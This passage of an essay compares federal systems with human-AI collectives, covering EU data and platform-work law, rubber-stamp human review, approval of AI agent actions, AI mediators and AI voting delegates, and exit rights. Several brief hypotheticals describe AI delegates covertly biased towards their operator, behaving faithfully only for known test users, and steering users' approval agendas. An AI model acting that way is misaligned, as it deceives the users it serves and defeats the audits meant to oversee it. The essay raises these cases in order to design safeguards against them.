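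The amendment has not become law. National governments dropped it from an early draft of their common position, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced agreement on that position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The privacy group noyb analyzed more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament for its *Ranking*. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations can start only then. Until they end, the current Article 22 applies and the Commission's version could return.

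According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the governments' position would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems without asking for consent, on the basis of their own "legitimate interest". Many companies already claim this basis, but its legality is disputed. Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object, but companies could use their data unless they did.

Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute expects the Commission's proposal to weaken employees' data protection rights. The audit of Uber's pricing depended on those rights.

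### Who may dismiss a platform worker

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, goes further than Article 22 by requiring a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The worker's consent cannot remove this requirement. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the training and authority to override those systems, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

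The directive also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether someone will join a union. These bans resemble a federal reserved power more closely than anything in Article 22 does, because they take the decision away from the platform's managers as well as its software.

The rule on dismissal, by contrast, reserves the decision to a human who works for the platform. The equivalent in a federation would be requiring a federal official to personally sign any order closing a state's schools. This might slow the federal government down, but the state would still not control its schools. Rules that require a human decision limit which decisions AI may take over, but they do not by themselves give the worker any autonomy.

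The directive still lets algorithms set fees and assign jobs, as long as platforms inform workers and review the effects. If an algorithm stopped offering a driver good trips, the driver might leave without anyone dismissing them. A court could decide that this harms the driver as much as suspension would, but the driver would first have to find out that it had happened.

For most workers, the directive is not yet enforceable. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, cites the EU's figure of more than 28 million people working through platforms. Stawiska reported that all but four EU members missed the deadline for writing the directive into national law. The German government had published no draft by late September, when Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) noted that the upper house had formally asked for a bill.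 Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to apply from January 2027. The GDPR binds companies directly, but a worker generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until there is a national law. The power to delay protects member states against the EU, but while they use it, workers lack the directive's protection against platforms.

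### When the AI is the most competent level

Subsidiarity began as a principle about people and later extended to states. Pope Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* (1891), an encyclical on industrial labor, held that the state must not absorb the individual or the family. Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, when he called it gravely wrong to take from individuals "what they can accomplish by their own initiative and industry" and give it to the community. He wrote that a larger body should help its members and "never destroy and absorb them".

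Leo XIV has brought AI into this line of teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed the encyclical, which concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence", on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The principle he inherits applies fairly clearly to AI. On Pius's formulation, if a person can manage their own money, an AI system's ability to manage it better is no reason to take the task away from them. The duty to help also favors AI that teaches people to do things over AI that does things for them.

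People often summarize subsidiarity as giving each decision to the lowest level competent to make it. If "competent" means "best", the principle offers no protection against AI that does everything better than people, because every decision would move to the AI, each time with a good justification.

The EU treaty has a stricter test, which lets the EU act only if its members cannot sufficiently achieve the goal themselves and the EU can achieve it better. An invented example shows how much the first condition matters. Each score, out of 100, measures how well a person or an AI system handles a task.

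| Task | Person | AI | Who decides if the best level decides | Who decides if 60 is good enough | Who decides if 80 is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household budget | 85 | 95 | AI | Person | Person |
| Weekly schedule | 75 | 90 | AI | Person | AI |
| Choosing insurance | 65 | 95 | AI | Person | AI |
| Tax return | 50 | 98 | AI | AI | AI |

With a standard of 60, the person keeps three of the four tasks even though the AI is better at all of them. But the standard may rise as people get used to what AI can do, because a result that once seemed acceptable can start to look negligent. At 80, the person keeps only the budget. If lack of practice then lowers their budgeting score by 10 points, they lose that task too. As with the Swiss voters, all three tasks could be lost without anyone breaking the rules.

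A collective could slow this down by fixing the standard in advance and letting only the members raise it. It could also refuse to count a loss of skill that the AI caused. Neither measure would help with tasks that people have never done well enough.

### Choices that do not depend on competence

One argument for reserving some decisions to individuals is that these choices belong to a person however badly they make them. English law applies a version of this principle in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, under which adults can make their own decisions if they can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack this capacity. The test is whether the person can decide at all, so it does not matter whether someone or something else would decide better.

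The act also lists decisions that nobody may make for someone who lacks capacity, including consenting to marriage or sex and voting in an election. These come closest to a true reserved power for individuals. The drawback is that a person who cannot consent to marriage cannot marry.

One philosophical argument for treating such choices differently is that an AI system can be better at a task only relative to a goal, and some choices set the goal. Suppose Ines is choosing between a well-paid job and one that leaves her evenings free. AI can tell her what each job pays and how people in similar jobs feel about their work, but how much her evenings matter is partly up to her.

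One objection to reserving the choice of a job to the individual is that AI might predict more accurately than a person which job she will later be glad she took. This is a strong reason to let AI choose if all that matters is how satisfied she ends up, but if it also matters that she directs her own life, the prediction is only useful advice. Better AI will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether making a choice has value apart from the result. Those who think it has none should accept that good enough AI would leave no decisions reserved to individuals.

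People who do value making the choice still have to say where the sphere ends. It is easiest to defend for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. If driverless cars became far safer than human drivers, "I want to drive myself" would be a weak reason to put other people on the road at risk. Tight integration makes this problem worse because more of what each person does affects everyone else. A member who ignores the shared schedule delays other people's work, and their neighbors can then use the argument that defeated Filburn. A collective would probably have to name some protected choices, such as marriage, faith, medical treatment and occupation, and accept some burden on other members.

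Another question is whether people may hand these choices over voluntarily. Forbidding them to take an AI's advice on whom to marry would itself restrict their agency. A rule that lets them take the choice back at any time, and bars employers and services from requiring them to hand it over, would avoid this. The only remaining danger would be that they gradually stop wanting to choose.

### A human signature on an AI's decision

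Reserving a decision for a human achieves little if the human merely signs what AI has prepared. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the closures as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

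Human review of software decisions can be very quick, and it can rarely change the result. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. In Poland, job centers began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

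People who rarely override software may still be making their own decisions. If the software is nearly always right, a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with it. This is a weakness of the SCHUFA test, because people could follow a score "in almost all cases" out of either blind trust or sound judgment.

Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 dismissals and 50 of them are mistakes. One manager studies the files and rejects 50 recommendations, 40 of them mistaken. Another rejects 50 at random to look conscientious, and on average catches two or three mistakes. Both have an override rate of 5 percent. To tell them apart, someone could add recommendations known to be wrong and count how many each manager catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display. The test needs safeguards so that no one loses their job because of a planted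 recommendation.

Incentives matter as much as time. If agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a written explanation and 20 minutes, a manager with a long queue will usually agree. Managers also risk more by overriding a system that turns out to be right than by following one that turns out to be wrong. Requiring a reason for both choices would remove part of this difference, though managers could have AI write the reasons. RAND's minimum levels of human participation have the same weakness, since they measure how many people take part but not whether those people decide anything.

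The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to recognize their own tendency to rely too much on those systems. But EU lawmakers postponed this requirement, along with others, in the part of the Digital Omnibus that, as Cornelißen notes, has been in force since July.

As AI makes fewer mistakes, accuracy will become a weaker reason for keeping human reviewers. The history of federations suggests another reason. A center that needs a human signature on every dismissal depends on people, much as Switzerland's federal government depends on the cantons. If it tried to dismiss 2,000 workers for organizing a strike, the managers who must sign could refuse or tell the newspapers. This protects the workers only if the managers know what they are signing and can refuse without serious harm to themselves.

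## Votes and vetoes at the center

A manager who refuses to sign a dismissal uses a kind of veto, but the manager works for the platform. Federations give member states their own votes and vetoes inside the central government. They differ in who casts a state's vote and whether one state can block a decision alone.

| Device | Example | Who casts the unit's vote | Can one unit block a decision? |
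|---|---|---|---|
| Upper house of elected members | US Senate | Two senators, whom the state's voters elect | No |
| Upper house of governments | German Bundesrat | The state government | No |
| Double majority | Most EU laws | A national minister | No, it takes at least four countries |
| Unanimity | EU tax laws | A national minister | Yes |
| Council of governments | Canada's first ministers' meetings | The provincial premier | No, but a province can refuse to take part |

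A double majority requires agreement by two counts. Most EU laws need the support of 55 percent of the governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population, so neither a few large countries nor many small ones can decide alone. Councils of governments have less formal power because cooperation in them is voluntary. In *Committed to Cooperation*, Schnabel compares nine federations and argues that such councils can still be a strong safeguard against a center that encroaches and against states that shirk their duties or shift burdens onto others.

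### Representation or courts

In 1954 the American legal scholar Herbert Wechsler argued that the states' role in the federal government protects them so well that courts seldom need to. Baker (2001), in *Putting the Safeguards Back into the Political Safeguards of Federalism*, lists the protections he identified, including the states' seats in the Senate, their control over congressional districts and voter qualifications, and the Electoral College, which elects the president state by state. Wechsler also believed that American politicians treated each new federal law as an exception that needed a special reason.

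The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this view by five votes to four in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), a case about whether federal minimum-wage and overtime rules applied to a public transit system. Judges had tried to shield the states' "traditional" functions but had not found a workable test for them. One ruling had counted public parks as traditional, although people in the 1890s could remember when taking land for a park would have seemed new. The states also appeared to be doing well in Congress. Federal grants to states and localities had grown from $7 billion to $96 billion in 25 years, and several major labor and business laws exempted the states.

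Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that members of Congress belong to the federal government once they take office, whichever state elected them. He thought that the states' success in winning money was not evidence of whether politicians would respect constitutional limits, and that the ruling made federal officials the sole judges of their own power. The grants are also ambiguous evidence because a state that relies on federal money has more to lose by defying the federal government.

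Kramer (1994), in *Understanding Federalism*, agrees that courts are bad at dividing power but finds Wechsler's safeguards flimsy. Under the original Constitution, state legislatures chose senators but could not recall them during their six-year terms. Legislatures sent senators voting instructions and occasionally shamed a disobedient one into resigning, but by 1860 the instructions no longer mattered. Since 1913 voters have elected senators directly, which gives senators a reason to compete with governors and other state officials for credit for new services.

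A vote at the center is also worth less than the power to decide separately. Kramer borrows an example with two states of 100 people each, where 70 people in one and 40 in the other want to ban smoking in public buildings. A joint majority vote bans it in both states and pleases 110 people. If each state decides for itself, only the first bans smoking, and 130 people get what they want.

Kramer thinks the states are protected mainly by political parties, which tie the fortunes of federal and state politicians together. Bulman-Pozen's *Partisan Federalism* (2014) describes a more combative process, in which party rivalry leads states to demand autonomy, pass laws that the federal government rejects and fight federal programs from within. If so, a state's resistance probably weakens when the party that governs it wins the presidency.

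### The price of a veto

Germany's Bundesrat avoids the problem with senators because its members are the state governments themselves. But *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) explains that with such direct participation, policy tends to get stuck when central decisions need the unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement of member governments. Scharpf found this both in programs that Germany's federal and state governments ran jointly and in the European Community, the forerunner of the EU.

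The outcome depends on what happens when members fail to agree. If they fail at the first negotiation, everyone remains free to act alone, so nobody has to accept a bad deal. Once a joint policy exists, it stays in force when they fail to agree, and it can last as long as a single member prefers it to the alternatives. The Community's farm policy produced huge surpluses, and Europeans paid for it through high food prices and the taxes that financed the subsidies. Members may also have given up the right to act alone, in which case those who cannot change the joint policy cannot solve the problem at home either.

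Suppose the five members of a housing cooperative agree to let an AI system control the heating and to require all five votes for any change to its settings. Then the building gets new insulation. Lower settings would now benefit four members by 10 each and cost the fifth 5, but the fifth can block the change. The four could pay the fifth 6 and still gain 34 between them, though the fifth then has a reason to hold out for more. Germany's federal government often bought consent this way, and its share of total revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983.

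Vetoes can also serve purposes unrelated to protecting the states. In *No Exit from the Joint Decision Trap*, Scharpf (2005) describes how opposition parties that control enough state governments can defeat federal laws in the Bundesrat to weaken the government before an election. A commission set up in 2003 to reform the system agreed on about 80 percent of the issues and then failed, mainly over education, though a 2006 reform did narrow the range of laws that need the Bundesrat's consent. For decades the system also produced workable compromises, through regular conferences of ministers and dozens or even hundreds of specialist committees. Compromise was easier because the states carry out most federal laws and therefore wanted to shape them more than block them.

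A human-AI collective could avoid part of the trap by having an AI system's authority over a decision expire, for example every two years, unless the members renewed it. Failure to agree would then return the decision to the members, which helps as long as they can still make it. A large group would almost never renew unanimously, however. If each of a million members were independently 99.999 percent likely to agree, the chance of all of them agreeing would be about 1 in 22,000. Individual vetoes are therefore practical mainly for decisions about the holder's own affairs.

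### Approving what a system proposes

An AI assistant that has to ask before it sends a payment or deletes a file gives its user a veto of this kind. Usage records suggest that people seldom refuse. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users switched on automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. That works for code they can test and restore, but it would not work for a payment nobody can reverse.

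Unlike the programmers, who nearly always agreed with the computer, doctors mostly override drug warnings. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors dismissed between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings from their prescribing software. Both groups usually chose the click that let them get on with their work.

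People can review a system's output better when they have information of their own. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had the caller's account, whereas the Cigna doctors reportedly had no time to look at anything besides the system's output.

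Military targeting puts approvers under the greatest time pressure. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single officer approving every strike would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour, so the pace alone does not show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

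One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

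If old intelligence caused the error, more time with the same file would not have revealed the school. An approver would have needed a second source, such as recent satellite images, and enough authority to stop the strike. A human could have made the final decision even if the software determined what that human saw. The people in Minab had no approval rights in the American chain of command.

Ordinary users may be better protected if the system asks for their approval less often. A person who gets 200 requests a day and spends 10 seconds on each uses 33 minutes and probably reads little. The same person could give ten important requests three minutes each in slightly less time. But if the AI system decides which ten are important, it has a form of agenda control. The user could keep that power by choosing in advance some categories that always need approval, such as payments above a certain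 amount, and by having the system treat no answer as a refusal.

### A machine that drafts compromises

Approval rights let people reject a proposal but give them little say in writing it. AI mediators could give them more. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

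Small groups, typically of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predictions as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked them, criticized the winner in writing and ranked a set of revised statements. A round took about 15 minutes.

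To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers picked one member at random from each of 75 groups of six to write statements, with a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants preferred the statement revised after criticism to the original in 64 to 68 percent of choices. Members' opinions also converged, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator.

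The margin over the human mediators is modest, and those mediators were briefly trained participants rather than professionals. Speed may matter more. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that the machine took seconds where people took several minutes, so it could in principle serve much larger groups. The essay also reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Giving minorities extra weight is a political choice, and a group should be able to make it knowingly.

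A person's influence also depends on how well the model predicts their preferences, because members vote only on statements that have won the simulated election. In a group split three to two, one wrong prediction could keep the majority's preferred statement off the list, and nobody would know. The Knight essay warns that predictions may be worse for people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to explain their views. It suggests counting uncertain predictions differently, but says this cannot fully correct a biased model.

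Mediators of this kind might ease Scharpf's trap by quickly finding changes that every member prefers to the existing policy. They would not help when a member gains from the failure itself, as an opposition party might before an election. Mediators also depend on people being willing to use them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI than one led by people. If those who distrust AI stay away, even a fair mediator will produce a compromise without their input.

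Some critics worry about what people miss when a machine mediates. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Habermas Machine participants wrote in private and never had to answer one another. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, say that much of the value of agreeing on a common agenda comes from the process, in which citizens learn to take one another's interests into account. A group that has to live with its disagreements for years would probably miss this process, though one that only needs to pick a boiler may not.

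### Delegates that vote

An AI delegate votes in a person's place. In *Large Language Models as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on Brazilians' choices among policies proposed in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's remaining choices better than assuming that everyone supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated more than 50,000 AI voters in real elections and found that their choices were much less consistent with people's when the ballots were complex. Predicting a vote in a study is also easier than representing someone on a question nobody has asked them yet.

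Delegates that are right most of the time can still change the result of a vote if their errors favor one side. Suppose 52 percent of members support a proposal and 48 percent oppose it. If delegates miscast 10 percent of the votes on each side, the proposal still wins, with 51.6 percent. If they miscast 10 percent of supporters' votes and none of opponents', it loses, with 46.8 percent. In both cases every member's delegate is at least 90 percent accurate, so no one could detect the problem from their own experience. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that AI agents may act in concert because one company owns them or because they serve an interest group, while most models of human-AI societies assume that agents are independent.

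Lazar and Cuéllar see a hopeful side to delegates, because an agent could also warn its user of manipulation, protect their data and assert their rights. This assumes the agent serves only its user. Lazar and Cuéllar also describe how someone could buy the company behind a trusted AI companion and secretly use the companion to steer the people who rely on it.

### What independence would require

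A delegate that the center trains and runs is like the members of Congress in Powell's dissent, who belong to the federal government no matter which state elected them. It may cast most votes as its user would, and that could be good enough on matters where the center has no stake. But when the user and the center disagree, the center can retrain or replace the delegate, while the user can only give it instructions. State legislatures similarly instructed their senators, but the instructions lost force because the legislatures had no reliable way to punish disobedience.

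An independent delegate would have to answer to its user in ways the center could not undo. The user would need to be able to see how it voted and why, overrule it before a vote took effect, and dismiss it without losing their own vote. An update or a change of owner should not alter how it votes without the user's consent.

Even these powers would come only after developers had made choices that shape much of a delegate's behavior. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data, the labels, the model's design and the goals it learns to pursue. A few people typically make these choices now, and the paper proposes ways to make them collectively. This would spread control more widely, but the majority could still shape the delegate of someone who disagreed with them.

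Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer to that problem in *Living constitutions*. They want citizens to help write and revise a document of principles that a national AI model learns to follow. They fear that without it the model would adopt the norms of the leading AI companies. Where disagreement persists, the document would keep a minority version with the same standing as the majority's. In their computer simulations, the document remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. A center that chose the committee's members could therefore control the document.

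Testers independent of the center could also check whether delegates are loyal to their users. They could create artificial users with known opinions, some opposed to the center's interests, and count how often each delegate votes against its user's opinions. An error rate of 5 percent on ordinary questions and 20 percent on questions about the center's powers would be strong evidence of bias, though the testers would have to check that the questions about the center weren't harder. They would also have to hide which users were artificial, or the center could make delegates vote faithfully only for those users.

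Lazar and Cuéllar would not let AI delegates make some decisions, however loyal the delegates were. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about, and few can follow how a large AI model works. Human representatives' reasoning is hidden too, but they have to defend their votes in public and voters can remove them. Members of a large collective could not vote personally on everything, so some delegation seems unavoidable. They could let delegates vote on bus timetables, for example, and still vote themselves on what delegates may decide.

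## Exit: leaving, opting out and switching

Members who lose every vote can still try to leave. Leaving ends the harm for those who go, and the threat of it gives the center a reason to listen to complaints. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and studied how they affect each other.

Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman saw Nigeria's state railway lose freight to trucks without improving. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. Losing their money put little pressure on the railway because the government covered its losses. In East Germany in 1989, exit and voice grew together. Tens of thousands of people fled through neighboring countries while growing crowds demanded reform at home, some chanting "We are staying here". The government could not replace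 the workers it was losing.

### Seceding, opting out and moving

Secession takes a whole territory out of a federation, including residents who want to stay. Just before Quebec's 1995 independence referendum, the Cree and Inuit in the north of the province held their own votes, and about 95 percent of voters opposed leaving Canada with Quebec.

A state can also stay in the union and opt out of one policy. Quebec has run its own public pension plan since 1966, and Denmark kept its currency when most of the EU adopted the euro. A state loses much less by opting out than by seceding, but other members may object if it keeps the benefits. In October 2026 Alberta asked its voters whether the province should be able to leave federal programs and still receive the money for them. Cournoyer (2026), in *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*, reported that the proposal was heading for defeat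 with only a small share of the votes counted.

Individuals can also move from one state to another. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people could choose a town much as shoppers choose goods, by moving to the one whose taxes and services suit them. His theory assumes that they can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. In *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, Vallier (2018) argues that leaving a state can sometimes be more effective than public debate at getting it to change its laws.

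Moving to another state has protected people when states' rights did not. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million Black Americans left the South, where state governments kept most of them from voting. They could go because other states had different laws and could not turn them away.

### Writing a right to secede into the constitution

Few constitutions let a member state secede. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, counts 60 that forbid it fairly explicitly, and most say nothing about it.

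Sunstein's *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991) makes the best-known case against a constitutional right to secede. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Secession*, he thinks a constitution should push citizens to persuade one another. A minority that could leave whenever it lost might not try to persuade others, or might use the threat of leaving as a veto over the majority.

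The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that a constitution can make secession possible but slow by requiring supermajorities and waiting periods like those for constitutional amendments. He adds that states may refuse to join an untested union unless they know they can get out. Daniel Weinstock also defends a constitutional right to leave in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001).

Huysmans (2018), in *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, argues that prospective members of a union are most likely to want an exit clause when they differ from the other members and will have no veto over policy changes. This seems to be part of why the European Union has such a clause. The same reasoning makes exit important in a human-AI collective, where individual vetoes over common decisions are impractical.

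Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, shows how a conditional right to leave can work. Its constitution lets Nevis leave if two thirds of the island's voters agree. In 1998 only about 62 percent voted to leave, so Nevis stayed. The Soviet constitution promised its republics a right to secede but gave them no workable way to use it, and International IDEA says the clause had very little to do with the country's collapse.

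Countries whose constitutions grant a right to secede have broken up more often than others, but with less violence. The clause may not have caused either pattern, since fragile countries may be more likely to adopt one.

Philosophers also disagree about when secession is morally justified. Some accept it only as a last resort against serious injustice, while others think a majority in the territory may simply choose it. The stricter view is reasonable when a region secedes from a state, because the region takes land and unwilling residents with it. A person who leaves a collective takes neither, so there is little reason to make them prove mistreatment first.

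### When a way out weakens the union

*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar, 2006) shows why a better exit option may not always help the unit that holds it. As in Bednar's earlier model, governments are tempted to cheat a little and cannot reliably tell one another's cheating from bad luck. When results look bad enough, they all retaliate by complying less for a while, so even honest members go through occasional bad spells.

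In the simplest version, each of N governments holds back

x = m(1 − α)/(NδQ),

where m measures how much luck affects the results, α is the share of each contribution that comes back to a government, δ is how much it values the future, and Q is the severity of the punishment. Halving the punishment doubles the cheating.

A government that can leave a union will weigh leaving against staying at the start of a punishment, when membership is worth least. The invented numbers below follow Bednar's four cases. If punishments are severe, membership is worth 100 in normal times but only 60 when a punishment begins. Milder punishments can raise the 60 to 75 at most.

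| Value of leaving | What happens | What each member gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | The union works as well as it can | 100 |
| 70 | It survives with milder punishments and more cheating | 90 |
| 80 | It cannot last, because members would leave when punished | 80 |
| 110 | Members are better off apart | 110 |

In a union worth 100, a member that could get 80 by leaving does worse than one that could get only 50, because the more tempting alternative breaks up the union. Bednar therefore advises members of a productive union to make leaving as unattractive as possible.

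That advice is dangerous when one party is much stronger than the rest, since de Figueiredo's model implies that the center can take more when leaving is harder. Bednar's governments are all alike and none can exploit the others, unlike a company dealing with an individual. AI systems can also aim small penalties at the member who broke a rule, so a collective should have less need for the broad retaliation that exit undermines.

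A moderate exit fee can still make sense. *Making exit costly but efficient* models a union whose benefits to each member rise and fall, with exit penalties that lead members to leave only when that is best for all members combined. If a cooperative bought equipment for Ines, it could fairly ask her to pay for whatever it could not reuse, but it would have no similar reason to keep her records.

### Quebec

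Quebec nearly voted to leave Canada in a 1995 referendum. The result was 50.6 percent no and 49.4 percent yes, a difference of about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede on its own authority.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Reference* (1998) held that Quebec could not secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave in answer to a clear question, the other provinces and the federal government would have a duty to negotiate. The talks would have to respect the rights of minorities and of other Canadians, and the law would not fix their outcome in advance. The court left politicians to decide what counts as clear and said judges would not supervise the political side of the talks. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Veil, the Scales and the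 Sword* interprets the ruling as making secession difficult but not impossible.

Parliament responded by passing the Clarity Act (Government of Canada, *An Act to give effect to the requirement for clarity*, 2000). The House of Commons has 30 days to decide whether a proposed secession question is clear. A question fails if it only seeks a mandate to negotiate, or if it obscures the choice by mentioning other arrangements with Canada. Quebec's 1980 question, which asked for a mandate to negotiate, and its 1995 question, which mentioned an offer of partnership, would probably both have failed.

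After a vote, the House also decides whether the majority was clear, considering its size and the turnout. The act sets no threshold, so Quebec could vote 55 percent in favor and only then learn that this was not enough. As with the EU's yellow cards, the central body judges a claim made against it. Quebec passed its own law in 2000, under which half the votes plus one is enough.

The threat of exit gave Quebec a stronger voice. Within months of the 1995 independence referendum, the federal parliament recognized the province as a distinct society and barred ministers from proposing most constitutional amendments without Quebec's consent.

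Threatening to leave can also lose a party support. The separatist Parti Québécois promised another independence referendum and won the provincial election of October 2026, but without a majority, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Quebec separatists win election, vow independence vote* (2026). Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026) reports that the party might have won a majority without the promise. Its leader soon said that the referendum was not an immediate priority.

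Two weeks later, Albertans voted on whether to begin a process that could lead to a binding vote on independence. About 76 percent preferred to remain in Canada, according to early results reported in ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Separatist leader Keith Wilson treated the defeat as a complaint the country should hear, saying at least a quarter of Albertans wanted better treatment for the province.

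### Britain

Article 50 of the EU treaty lets a member state leave without anyone's permission. Once it gives notice, it has two years to agree on terms. After that, EU law stops applying to it even if the talks have failed, unless every other government agrees to more time.

Britain first used the possibility of leaving the EU to bargain. In February 2016 the other member governments offered concessions, including limits on welfare payments to newcomers from other member countries. The British still voted to leave that June, by 52 to 48 percent.

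The timetable favored the EU. Britain sold nearly half its exports to the other members, who sold a much smaller share of theirs to Britain, so a failure to agree threatened Britain more. The EU refused to discuss trade until the talks had made progress on money, citizens' rights and the Irish border. Britain gave notice in March 2017, needed three extensions and left in January 2020. The British government estimated the financial settlement at £35 billion to £39 billion.

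The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, assumes that leaving the European Union will eventually make the country's productivity about 4 percent lower than if it had stayed. Nobody can measure this directly. Many people who voted to leave also wanted their own parliament to make the laws, whatever the consequences. Britain regained control over trade policy and immigration.

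Britain left the EU, but Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods so that its border with the Republic of Ireland can stay open, and British ministers no longer vote on those rules. People who leave a human-AI collective could likewise remain bound by its rules without a say in them if their employer, bank and neighbors all stayed in it.

### What a person loses by leaving

Suppose Ines, from the housing cooperative, has used the same AI assistant for six years. It has stored her letters, medical questions and accounts, and even which cousins she avoids. A new assistant would need months to gather as much information. She would also struggle without any assistant if she had forgotten how to do her own paperwork.

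Her contacts could hold her back even more. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up. Many therefore used an app they would have preferred didn't exist. A shared AI system could trap people in the same way if their friends arranged everything through it.

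Some services might also stop dealing with people directly. In Sweden, nearly every working-age adult has BankID, an electronic ID run by the banks. No law requires it, but many everyday tasks are difficult without it. If clinics and landlords negotiated through AI agents and expected everyone else to do the same, a person without an agent could face the same difficulty.

A state that leaves a federation keeps its courts, tax offices and records. Ines would have to rebuild her equivalents or persuade the company she is leaving to hand them over.

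### Taking the data along

The GDPR makes switching somewhat easier in Europe. People can get the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, have it sent straight to a competitor. European data protection authorities read "provided" to include data the company records about their activity, such as a search history, but not what it infers.

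On that reading, Ines could take her messages, but probably not the assistant's conclusions about her, for example, that she worries about money. She could demand a copy of those conclusions under her separate right of access, though not in a form designed for another assistant to import.

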